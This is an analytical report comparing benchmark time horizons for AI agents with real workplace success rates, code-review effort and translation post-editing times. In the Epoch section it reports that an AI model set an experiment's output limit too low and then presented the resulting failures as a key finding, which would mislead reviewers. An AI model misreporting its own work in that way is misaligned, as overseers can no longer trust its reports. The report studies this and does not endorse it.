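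Naam compared the companies' internal horizons with METR-style horizons for the same models. He estimated the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate for the best model available from any company on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times as long as Google's.

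Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap to benchmark tasks being tidier than most real jobs, because researchers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

### Testing Naam's comparison

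The conversion from Epoch's index is imprecise. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 on software. Estimates based on overall scores therefore tend to make Astra's software horizon too long and Fable's too short.

However, a rough check without the index gives a similar ratio. A curve of METR's form through OpenAI's two October figures, each placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, has a 50 percent horizon of about two and a quarter hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. METR-style horizons of 40 hours and eight hours are 18 and 30 times as long, respectively. The second ratio is close to Naam's 33, so the index can't be the main source of the gap.

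The 33-fold ratio in hours makes the gap look much larger than the success rates do. Success falls off slowly as tasks lengthen, so a model whose success rate is cut in half regains its original rate only on much shorter tasks. Both descriptions are correct, but a manager deciding whether to give an agent a three-hour task needs to know that it succeeds about 46 percent of the time instead of 91.

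Naam's claim about slow growth depends heavily on the 80 percent level. The same calculation for March gives a 50 percent horizon of about 51 minutes, so that horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling every five months, which is slightly slower than METR's 131 days. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80 percent horizons are also extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours, so they are much less certain than the 50 percent ones. EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed the tasks they assign, which could distort growth at either level.

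#### Whose hours count

METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's September post refers only to the time a human would take. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, the two scales are very different. When METR compared the two groups on its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, two and a quarter hours of a researcher's time would be 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, which would close much or all of the gap at 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon would become one and a half to five hours, still short of eight hours. Adjusting for familiarity with the code could be the largest correction to Naam's figures, though METR's comparison covered few tasks and the ratio at OpenAI may be smaller.

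#### Which tasks staff assign

From August to mid-October, agents at OpenAI succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports these figures. An average over such different kinds of work depends on how much of each the staff assign. If they moved a third of their requests from writing this code to monitoring training runs, the average would rise by 18 percentage points without any change in the model.

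Staff also choose tasks based on what they think the model can do, which can bias the success rate in either direction. The rate rises if researchers stop assigning jobs that agents fail at, and falls if they see agents doing well and try more ambitious tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes adds to the problem, since these may often be tasks that a researcher abandoned halfway or whose results are hard to check.

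Some assigned tasks may be impossible, as when a researcher asks an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an idea work that never could. METR's tasks mostly exclude such cases, because a person has usually completed each one. Impossible tasks lower the measured horizon most at high success rates. If 15 percent of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the 80 percent horizon on the remaining tasks would be about half an hour, compared with 16 minutes for all tasks. Naam lists impossible tasks among three objections to his argument, along with doubts about the index and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies in his data.

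#### What an intervention means

The unaided success rate counts a task as a failure if a researcher intervened even once. In the September data, researchers intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If they intervened in exactly half of the successful tasks in October, a 35 percent unaided success rate would mean 70 percent success overall. If better models had reduced that share to a third, overall success would be about 53 percent. Many of the "failures" in the table may therefore be tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it or answered a question.

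METR's agents also work alone, so a ban on help does not by itself make OpenAI's measure stricter. But METR writes out everything an agent needs before it starts, while a researcher can begin with a short request and fill in the details later. Stepping in to do this may take a minute, or an hour of reading to work out what has gone wrong. A success rate doesn't measure that difference in the researcher's time.

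OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful despite all the steering. The median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep them. That question was hypothetical, but actual usage also suggests that researchers value the agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A 12-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that agents are only worth using for work that takes 12 minutes or less.

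Naam is right that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of task that staff at these companies can hand over and expect to get back finished. But his ratio of 33 is a poor estimate of how much the horizons overstate the models' abilities. It combines a real drop in success with a possible difference in whose working time is used to measure task length, and it uses the success level at which impossible tasks have the largest effect. At the 50 percent level, the gap is a factor of 18 if OpenAI's estimates of task length, like METR's, are for newcomers. If they are for OpenAI's own researchers, the ratios METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times would reduce the gap to a factor of between 1 and about 3.6.

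### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models against a standard closer to acceptance at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round with earlier models, which covered tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch scored each output on a list of requirements that it would apply to an employee, and considered a task ready to automate only if the score was 100 percent. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee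 had submitted it.

Some of the failures would take a reviewer a lot of work to find. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented this as a key finding about what the models could do. The write-up alone would have misled a reviewer, who would have had to examine the experiment's set-up to discover the mistake. Fable's main fault on a design task was much easier to see. It produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

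Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. METR found a similar pattern when it added open-ended tasks to its tests in November. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

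A model that scores 65 percent may be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues note that the requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and a reviewer still has to check every requirement to find the third that it missed. Epoch also removes tasks that models can already do. It dropped one that involved making a basic chart after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks makes it more likely that no model passes the rest, so the result of the November trial does not mean that AI can't do any of Epoch's work.

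### Lower success or a stricter check

METR's two studies come closest to isolating the effect of a stricter check, because they apply both tests and human review to the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes implies a 43 percent chance of success on a 1.3-hour task, and it passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time. Given the margin of error, the model did about as well on real projects as on METR's benchmark. Human review therefore accounts for almost all of the drop from the predicted 43 percent to zero. The March 2026 study gives the better estimate of the effect of human review, which cuts the success rate roughly in half.

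OpenAI's figures point to a different cause. Its classifier covers only tasks whose outcome it can establish, and there is no sign that it applies standards like a maintainer's. On tasks of four to eight hours, the gap between 35 percent and METR's predicted 84 percent therefore comes mostly from lower unaided success, or from a difference in how the two organisations measure length. If between a third and a half of the successes needed help, tasks that an agent finished after an intervention account for 18 to 35 of the 49 points. Epoch's trial probably reflects both causes, but it has no automatic score for the same outputs, so they can't be separated.

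The two effects could compound. If a maintainer would accept only half of the work that OpenAI counts as an unaided success, about 18 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks would come back ready to use. That estimate is probably too low for research code, much of which runs once and never has to meet the standards of a public library. It may be about right for software that other people will depend on.

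A stricter check can leave a model with no 50 percent horizon. If reviewers accept half of the outputs that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task, the model would have to pass the tests every time to reach 50 percent acceptance. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 percent of code by human contributors, so by the same standard those contributors would have no 80 percent horizon. A single round of comments and corrections might raise both acceptance rates considerably, but each round requires another review.

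Passing the tests therefore reduces a reviewer's work less than it seems to. The tests remove the failures that are easy to find, but roughly half of the code that passes is still unacceptable, and the reviewer has to read all of it to identify that half.

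## How review effort grows with the size of code and documents

Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on a 100-line code change and an hour on a 1,000-line change. The time doubles while the code grows tenfold, which gives a growth exponent of 0.3. The exponent is this low because the reviewer went through the longer change five times as fast, and probably missed more of its errors. At the first pace, the longer change would have taken five hours, and the exponent would have been 1.

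The hour measures the effort reviewers spent. The effort needed to find a fixed share of the errors can be much higher than that when reviewers speed up on long outputs. Companies log effort spent automatically, so they have data on it from millions of reviews. Effort needed is much harder to measure, because somebody has to find out how many errors the reviewer missed.

### Reading, interactions and context

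If checking required only reading, review time would grow in proportion to length, and the exponent would be 1. Interactions between parts raise the exponent, because *n* parts form *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs. A reviewer who needed one minute for each pair would spend 45 minutes on a program with 10 parts and about 83 hours on one with 100, which has 4,950 pairs.

Modular structure removes most of those pairs. Suppose a programmer divides the 100 parts into ten modules of ten, so that parts interact only within their own module and the modules interact only as wholes. Each module has 45 internal pairs and the ten modules form another 45, making 495 in total. If the programmer groups modules in the same way as the program grows, 1,000 parts have 4,995 pairs to check instead of 499,500, so the number of pairs grows almost in proportion to the program's size. The reviewer still has to confirm that the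 modules interact only in these ways, because a module that changes another module's data in a way that is easy to miss creates interactions that this count leaves out.

There is some evidence that defects are harder to catch when a change is spread across more of the codebase. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. Of nine factors that differed between the two groups, the number of directories a change touched best predicted whether reviewers would miss the defect. They were more likely to miss it when the change touched more directories, and less likely when they spent longer on the review. In *AgenticFlict* (2026), larger agent-written changes also conflicted more often with changes that other programmers were making at the same time.

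Learning the context, by contrast, makes review time grow more slowly than the length of the change, because a reviewer does much of it once, however long the change is. If it takes 20 minutes to learn what a change is for, and the reviewer then reads 200 lines an hour, a 50-line change takes 35 minutes and a 500-line change takes 170. Ten times the code takes about five times as long, so the exponent is about 0.7. It approaches 1 as changes get longer and the 20 minutes become a smaller share of the total.

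The context a reviewer needs grows with the codebase, though apparently not by much. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 reviewer comments on agent-written changes in 2,034 projects and found that 6.5 percent named something in the project outside the change. In one, the reviewer of a documentation edit pointed out a more commonly used function in a file the agent had not touched. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high in a project with ten times as many files, which would raise a share of 6.5 percent to about 8.6 percent. Farrag's method misses many of these references, so the true shares are probably higher. Changes written by people showed a similar increase.

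### Formal inspections and reading pace

The best data on effort and detection together come from the formal inspections that software companies held from the 1970s on. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure used at IBM. Four people, usually a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester, first study the code alone at about 125 lines an hour, then go through it together at about 150. At those rates, 1,000 lines take each person almost 15 hours and the team about 59, not counting repairs. Fagan limited meetings to two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that, and allowed two meetings a day.

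Fagan's rates fix the number of lines read per hour, which makes review time proportional to program length (an exponent of 1) by rule, so they can't show whether longer programs need slower reading. Bell Labs' *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) can't show this either. It uses several hundred inspections and later test results to relate effectiveness to hours of effort per thousand lines, and engineers used the model to set guidelines in the same unit.

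Fagan describes one large job for which both the effort and the share of errors found can be worked out. Two programmers at the insurance company Aetna wrote a program of 4,439 statements. The company's estimating software had predicted that the job would take 62 working days. At the rates Fagan gives, inspecting the design and then the code took each participant about 26 hours. Three to five people took part, so the total was roughly 80 to 130 hours. The inspections found 82 percent of all errors discovered by the end of the program's first six months of use.

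Assuming eight-hour days, the checking ratio was therefore between 0.16 and 0.26 on a job of about three working months. That is encouraging for long tasks, but it comes from one business program from 1975. Inspection teams also normally included the people who had designed and written the program, so some reviewers already knew it, whereas a reviewer of an AI's program would have to learn it from scratch.

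How fast inspectors work has a large effect on what they find. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises several studies of this effect, including Russell's from 1991. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Lines inspected per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

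Inspectors found about six errors an hour at each of three speeds, so when they went five times as fast, they found about a fifth as many errors per 100 lines. If the code was equally faulty each time, the share of errors they found was roughly proportional to the time they spent on each line. A reviewer who spends twice as long on ten times as much code would then find about a fifth as large a share of its errors.

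The code may not have been equally faulty, since inspectors can read simple code faster and it may contain fewer mistakes. An older study by Basili and Perricone, in the same summary, found a less regular pattern. Errors found per 100 lines fell from 1.6 at 50 lines an hour to 1.2 at 150 and 0.6 at 200, so the number found per hour more than doubled and then dropped. In both studies, inspectors found fewer errors per line when they read faster.

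A study at the networking company Cisco found a similar pattern, but it comes from SmartBear, which sells the review software that Cisco used. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's own account published by AgileConnection, reports that 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months. They found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review covered more than 200 lines. They found about 15 defects an hour, and more only when the review covered fewer than 150 lines. SmartBear recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, going no faster than 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

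SmartBear treats defects found per thousand lines as a measure of how well people reviewed. But a drop could also mean that large changes contained fewer defects per line, for instance because programmers had moved or copied existing code. In a blog post on the study, Conley says the defect records were not wholly reliable, so the researchers took their defect counts from a sample of 300 reviews. Conley also says that reviewers sometimes spent very different amounts of time on the same code. The limit of 400 lines is probably sensible advice, but the study doesn't show how long a larger change would take to review.

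The share of errors that ordinary reviews find also varies widely. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives a range from 8.5 to 92.7 percent across studies of inspections, with a median of 30 percent. When a company reports that review time per line has fallen, the share of errors its reviews find could be anywhere in that range, both before and after the change.

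### Whether size matters apart from pace

Several findings suggest that length itself makes review less effective, apart from people hurrying through long changes, so a steady pace may not be enough to keep detection constant. The 2007 summary cites Barnard and Price, who reported that inspectors found 72 percent more errors when the modules were smaller. Some of that difference may come from pace, because people also tend to read small modules more slowly, and the summary notes that no experiment had varied module size systematically. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two further studies that found less effective review of larger changes, and quotes a developer who could not review more than 50 lines properly.

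A later experiment by di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, compared reviews of one large change with reviews of the same code split into several coherent changes. Reviewers of the split version reported fewer false problems, but they found no more real defects and understood the purpose of the change no better. So splitting alone does not seem to restore detection. However, both groups reviewed the same total amount of code, so the experiment does not show what happens as a job grows.

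### Everyday review at large companies

Few companies still hold Fagan's meetings. Typically, one colleague reads a change on screen when they have time, and the review software records when the change arrived and when it was merged into the project. These records cover far more reviews than any inspection study, but the time between the two events includes waiting as well as reading.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9 million changes by more than 25,000 people at Google. The median change was 24 lines. Developers waited a median of less than an hour for the first feedback on a small change and about five hours on a very large one. If "small" means 24 lines and "very large" means 1,000, which Google's guidelines consider too large, the wait grew about fivefold while the code grew about fortyfold. That is an exponent of roughly 0.4, but for response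 time, most of which reviewers probably spent on other things.

In open-source projects, the size of a code change may have no relationship to how long it takes to merge. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022), in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, expected a moderate correlation but found none in 845,316 changes to 100 popular projects, or in another 401,790 reviews on two other platforms. These results don't show whether larger changes take more effort to check, because the data don't separate reviewing time from waiting time, so a ten-minute review that starts two days late looks the same as a review that takes two days.

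Farrag cites a study at Microsoft that comes closest to measuring review quality. The share of useful review comments fell as a change touched more files. It also rose during a reviewer's first year, which fits the idea that much of the effort of reviewing goes into learning the project.

### Agent-written pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change that a programmer, or now an AI agent, submits to a project for review. Several research groups have studied large collections of agent-written pull requests from GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects. The reviewers didn't have to meet a fixed standard, so the studies measure only how much effort they spent, often indirectly.

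Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, analysed 33,707 pull requests from 2,807 projects. They measured effort as the number of reviews and comments, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with the size of the change. The correlation doesn't show how fast effort rises with size, so it doesn't give a growth exponent. The relationship also depends heavily on the project. A predictor using size alone ranked later pull requests from the most laborious fifth above ordinary ones 93 percent of the time, but only 65 percent of the time in projects that were not in its training data. Guessing would give 50 percent.

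More than a quarter of those pull requests merged within a minute. These had a median size of 68 changed lines, which would take almost half an hour to inspect at the pace of Fagan's meetings. Some developers may have read the code before they opened the pull request, since they had asked for it themselves, but the records don't distinguish them from any who never read it.

Comments are also an unreliable measure of human effort because AI agents write many of them. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments on agent-written pull requests, and 58 percent of the reviewed pull requests had comments only from agents. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. When Dao and colleagues repeated their classification without the bots' messages, 99 percent of pull requests stayed in the same category.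 Bots therefore probably don't explain the link with size, although counting comments still treats a one-word comment the same as an hour's analysis.

Researchers also disagree about whether people check agents' code more or less than human code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agent-written pull requests merge several times faster and attract less discussion per line. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports faster merging. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of human review.

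Agarwal and colleagues distinguish how closely a reviewer reads, how much they review per hour, and how many faults they catch, any of which could explain such numbers. A quick merge could mean the reviewer was skilled or careless. Their results changed direction depending on whether the developer who had started the agent counted as an independent reviewer. Review habits also changed over time. In mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to the 14 percent for human code. An exponent for review effort in 2025 might therefore be wrong a year later, even if the code were no harder to check.

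#### Acceptance and missed defects

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that larger agent-written changes are somewhat less likely to merge, even after controlling for which agent wrote the code and how much reviewers engaged with it. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers 33,596 pull requests, unmerged ones changed more lines than merged ones, but the difference was small (Cliff's delta of 0.17). A randomly chosen unmerged pull request was larger than a randomly chosen merged one about 58 percent of the time.

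*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found no significant link between the number of files or directories changed and whether a change was merged. Each additional commit, or saved step in the work, reduced the odds of merging by about 5 percent. Since large changes tend to have more commits as well as more files, the commit count may have accounted for part of the effect of size.

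*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) provides some evidence on what reviewers let through. It ran an automatic code-quality checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Some agents' fixes had many more problems than others', but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers divided by the number of lines changed. The number of problems that get through therefore seems to rise roughly in line with size. Most of the problems were poor style or structure, and a smaller number were bugs, often severe ones. The study did not record how long anyone had spent on review, so it can't show how much effort it would have taken to catch them.

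In *Who Approved This?* (2026), an engineer at a financial technology startup said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." A diff is the list of lines that a change adds or removes. A second engineer there thought that review mattered when it tested the change against something outside the diff, such as boundary values, and added little when it meant only reading. If that is typical, reading time may not be a good guide even to how thoroughly people check.

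Faults that reviewers miss have to be fixed later. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study in which agents' code needed corrections after merging at 1.49 times the rate of human code. But the paper shows that such results depend on what researchers measure, and the study compared agents with people rather than small changes with large ones.

### Spreadsheets and other documents

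Spreadsheets fall between programs and documents, and long formulas cause the same trouble as long changes. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on financial controls, cites an experiment by Panko in which people caught errors in long formulas much less often than in short ones. A long formula usually draws on many cells, so the inspector has to keep more relationships in mind. Fagan's procedure also covered written designs, at 100 lines an hour for private study and 130 for the meeting, slightly slower than for code.

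The growth exponent for other documents should depend on how closely their parts are connected. A translator can check most sentences one at a time against the original, which should keep the exponent near 1. In a contract, a definition on page 2 can change the meaning of a payment clause on page 30, so a lawyer has to check each clause against the definitions it uses. If every clause uses the same ten definitions, this work still grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and it grows faster only if clauses often modify one another. A research report is harder to check because its conclusion depends on every step in the evidence, and no test suite can detect a missing step.

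### Estimating the growth exponent

The table gives the growth exponent that each kind of evidence implies when size is measured in lines of code. Only the last two rows are about constant detection, and both depend on assumptions.

| Evidence | Measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrjavets and colleagues | Time until a change merges | About 0 |
| Sadowski and colleagues | Wait for first feedback | About 0.4 |
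| Fagan | Inspection time at recommended rates | 1, by rule |
| Russell's inspections | Time needed for constant detection, if only pace matters | About 1 |
| Barnard and Price's modules | Time needed for constant detection, if size also matters | 1.2 to 1.4 |

Russell's figures give an exponent of 1 because detection there was roughly proportional to time per line, so a reviewer must keep the same pace to find the same share of errors. The last row assumes that size alone accounts for Barnard and Price's 72 percent and that reviewers could offset it by spending 72 percent longer on each line. The exponent would be 1.24 if the large modules were ten times the size of the small ones, and 1.39 if they were four times the size. The summary of Barnard and Price's study does not give the sizes.

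None of these studies of code review measured how the time reviewers need to find a fixed share of errors grows as changes go from a few dozen lines to many thousands. To measure this, researchers would have to plant known errors in programs of very different lengths and let reviewers work until they had found, say, 80 percent. Until someone does, an exponent a little above 1 seems the best guess for well-structured code, though it could be much higher for tangled code. The low exponents in the first two rows mostly reflect when reviewers were available and how closely they chose to read, so they are a poor basis for forecasting the effort of checking longer work.

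Review effort also depends on the standard the user sets. Keeping the number of remaining errors constant, rather than their share, requires more thorough review as the output grows. Suppose a reviewer misses 30 percent of the errors in a 500-line program. A 5,000-line program with the same density of errors has ten times as many, so the reviewer could miss only 3 percent of them. If each additional hour finds a constant fraction of the errors that remain, the review takes almost three times as long per line, or 29 times as long in total. Review time then grows as program length to the power of about 1.5, even without any interactions between parts.

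Bad work, however, becomes easier to reject as it gets longer. If a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing each serious error, an output with one such error gets through 70 percent of the time, and an output with ten gets through only 3 percent of the time. A quick look may therefore be enough to send back a long first draft. The review that takes the most effort comes later, when an agent has fixed everything the reviewer noticed and only hard-to-see errors remain.

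### Lines of code and hours of work

Time horizons measure tasks in human hours, but the amount of code written per hour varies widely. Aetna's program had about nine statements per predicted hour of work. In METR's comparison of tests and human review, the maintainers' own changes averaged over 500 lines for 1.3 hours of work, or nearly 400 lines an hour. At the pace of Fagan's meetings, one person would need more than three hours to review such a change, over twice as long as it took to make. Much of it may have been tests and documentation, which are quicker to read, but for work like this the checking ratio could be high even on short tasks.

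To get from one scale to the other, suppose that verification cost grows with the number of lines *L* to the power *m*, and that the number of lines grows with task length *t* to the power *g*:

$$V \propto L^{m}, \qquad L \propto t^{g}, \qquad \text{so } V \propto t^{\,mg}$$

The growth exponent in hours, *b*, is *m* times *g*. If *m* is 1.25 and the amount of code grows in proportion to the hours, *g* is 1 and *b* is also 1.25. But if longer tasks involve more thinking per line and *g* is only 0.7, *b* is about 0.9, and long tasks are slightly easier to check relative to their length. The code review findings are therefore compatible with either a rising or a falling checking ratio.

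For debugging, *g* may be close to zero, because a week's search can end in a three-line fix. Under the formula, checking would then take the same few minutes however long the search was, which is too optimistic. Even if the fault no longer appears in a test, the change might only hide it, and the reviewer may have to follow much of the agent's reasoning about the cause to rule that out. Inspection speeds also vary widely among ordinary programs of the same length. Fagan reports that Aetna's team worked through its business program four to six times faster than IBM's teams worked through systems software.

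Some engineers no longer find line counts a useful guide to review effort. InfoQ (2026) quotes the engineering team at the software company Rootly, which now pays more attention to a change's "blast radius", meaning how much damage it could do if it were wrong.

The typical pull request has grown much more slowly than time horizons. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* gives medians of 44 lines in July 2025 and 72 in June 2026 for a group of companies. DX sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, and its median mixes human and AI work. Over the same 11 months, a horizon that doubled every 131 days would have grown about sixfold. Most pull requests are still small jobs, and developers split large jobs into several pull requests to keep each one readable. If a month of an agent's work arrives as 40 pull requests, each may pass review without anyone checking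 how they fit together.

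## What translators' correction of machine output shows

Post-editing is a translator's correction of machine-translated text. Translation companies have paid for it and timed it for decades, so it probably provides the longest commercial record of people checking unreliable machine output. Green, Heer and Manning trace conferences on the subject back to at least 1981 in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013). The timing data are also cleaner than those for code review, where much of the logged time is waiting. Translation software times the work on each sentence, and researchers can compare that time with how long it takes to translate from scratch.

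How long a translator takes to correct machine output depends on the quality required. In light post-editing, translators fix only what would mislead or confuse a reader, while in full post-editing they aim for the quality of a good human translation. Slator's *Human Translation Speed 2023* quotes a post-editor who does 1,000 words an hour in light post-editing and 700 in full, so full post-editing takes him 43 percent longer for the same text. The studies below mostly concern full post-editing.

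Researchers also distinguish between the time a translator spends, the number of edits and the mental effort. A translator might spend a minute confirming a drug's name and then change nothing. Post-editing time includes repairs as well as checking, so it overstates the verification cost V(*t*) unless the text needs almost no repair.

### Speed compared with translation from scratch

Plitt and Masselot (2010), in *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing*, report a two-day trial at the software company Autodesk. Twelve translators worked from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish, on text chosen at random from the company's new material. They translated some jobs from scratch and corrected machine output, known as post-editing, for others. The researchers discarded one translator's work, and the other eleven were all faster when post-editing, by 74 percent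 on average. The gain ranged from 20 to 131 percent and was larger for slower translators. Autodesk's quality reviewers, who did not know which texts had been post-edited, found fewer mistakes in those texts than in the ones translated from scratch.

Plitt and Masselot found a 74 percent gain in speed, which is a 43 percent cut in time because the work takes 1/1.74, or about 57 percent, as long. Green and colleagues cite this result as a 74 percent cut in time, which would mean working almost four times as fast.

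Green and colleagues hired 16 professional translators for each of three languages, Arabic, French and German. The translators worked through 27 sentences from Wikipedia articles on subjects such as schizophrenia and the 1896 Olympics, some from scratch and some by correcting Google's translation. Correcting Google's output was faster in all three languages, though six of the German translators were faster from scratch. Online raters preferred the corrected translations. The paper gives the statistical significance of the time saving but not its size.

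Ordinary commercial work provides much larger datasets. In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) analysed 90 million words that 879 translators and revisers processed for one company, TranslateMedia, between 2019 and 2021. Most of the texts were marketing. Post-editing was on average 66 percent faster than translation from scratch, but the difference ranged from 130 percent faster for English to French to 7 percent slower for English to Swedish. For English to Polish, post-editing looked 18 percent faster overall, but the whole gain came from 11 percent of jobs with very fast recorded times, some of which were probably errors. In the remaining jobs, post-editing was slower on average. TranslateMedia also chose which jobs to post-edit, so those texts may have been easier.

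*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) reports much smaller gains in an English-to-Czech experiment. Fifteen professionals worked on news, legal, audit and technical texts, using output from 13 neural translation systems. Translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word. Post-editing took between 4.1 and 8.3 seconds per word, depending on the system, and was slower than translating from scratch for six of the 13. Only one person edited each system's version of each document, so differences between people probably explain much of the variation in these times.

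Large language models have also produced moderate gains. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators short texts that took ten minutes each without help. Those with access to one of 13 models finished in 31 percent less time. Their grades were slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time by a further 12.3 percent. At that rate, halving the time would take four or five tenfold increases.

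| Study | Work | Change in speed | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plitt and Masselot | Software company's texts | +74% | −43% |
| Terribile | Mostly marketing | +66% | −40% |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Four kinds of text, average of 13 systems | +3% | −3% |
| Merali | Ten-minute texts, language models | +45% | −31% |

Translators differ a great deal in every study. Merali found that a tenfold increase in training compute saved slower translators 21 percent of their time and faster ones only 5 percent. The faster ones may have less time to save. They don't seem to be careless, since Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, an experiment with 42 professionals, found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much their edits improved the text. In the code inspections, people who read faster did find fewer errors per line. But the *QE4PE* result compares different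 people, so it doesn't show what happens when the same person hurries.

Translators also misjudge their own speed. In *Perception vs. reality*, twenty media professionals thought post-editing was slower than translation in all four language directions they tried, but it was faster in two. Surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them could be wrong for the same reason.

### Editing time as machine translation improved

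If translators spent editing time only on fixing errors, that time would fall towards zero as machine translation improved. The best long-run data come from Translated, which sells translation and has an interest in showing progress. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes records of over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. According to The Next Web (2023), the average time to check and correct a machine translation fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in early 2023.

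The company expects the time to reach one second per word around 2028, and it calls that point a perfect translation. Its top professionals spend one second per word checking a colleague's translation that needs no changes. So half of the two seconds in 2023 was checking time, which better translation would not remove. The published average leaves out sentences that needed no edits. These have presumably become more common, so the time per word across all text has probably fallen faster than the average.

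Plitt and Masselot counted any gap of more than a second between keystrokes as a pause, which would include reading, thinking and looking things up. Machine translation cut typing time by 70 percent but pause time by only 31 percent. Pauses then made up 90 percent of post-editing time, so eliminating the remaining typing would have saved only another tenth of that time.

Zouhar and colleagues mixed unmarked professional human translations in with the machine output to measure how long checking takes when little needs repair. Translators still spent 3.2 seconds per word on these, 53 percent of the time needed to translate from scratch. They also made some changes, perhaps partly because they expected to find faults. Better machine output needed fewer edits but did not consistently take less time. One system's output needed among the fewest edits but took 8.0 seconds per word, more than all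 but one of the other systems.

Checking a translation takes at least as long as reading the source and the translation once. Terribile calculates that the fastest ordinary readers could read both at 9,900 words an hour, or about 0.4 seconds per word, but nobody checks a translation properly at that pace. The table gives each speed in seconds per word, and the ranges from Terribile cover the middle half of jobs.

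| Activity | Seconds per word | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading source and translation once | 0.4 | Terribile |
| Checking a flawless translation | 1 | Translated |
| Revising a colleague's translation | 0.9 to 3.0 | Terribile |
| Post-editing an unmarked human translation | 3.2 | Zouhar and colleagues |
| Post-editing machine translation | 2.5 to 6.8 | Terribile |
| Translating from scratch | 4.4 to 10.9 | Terribile |

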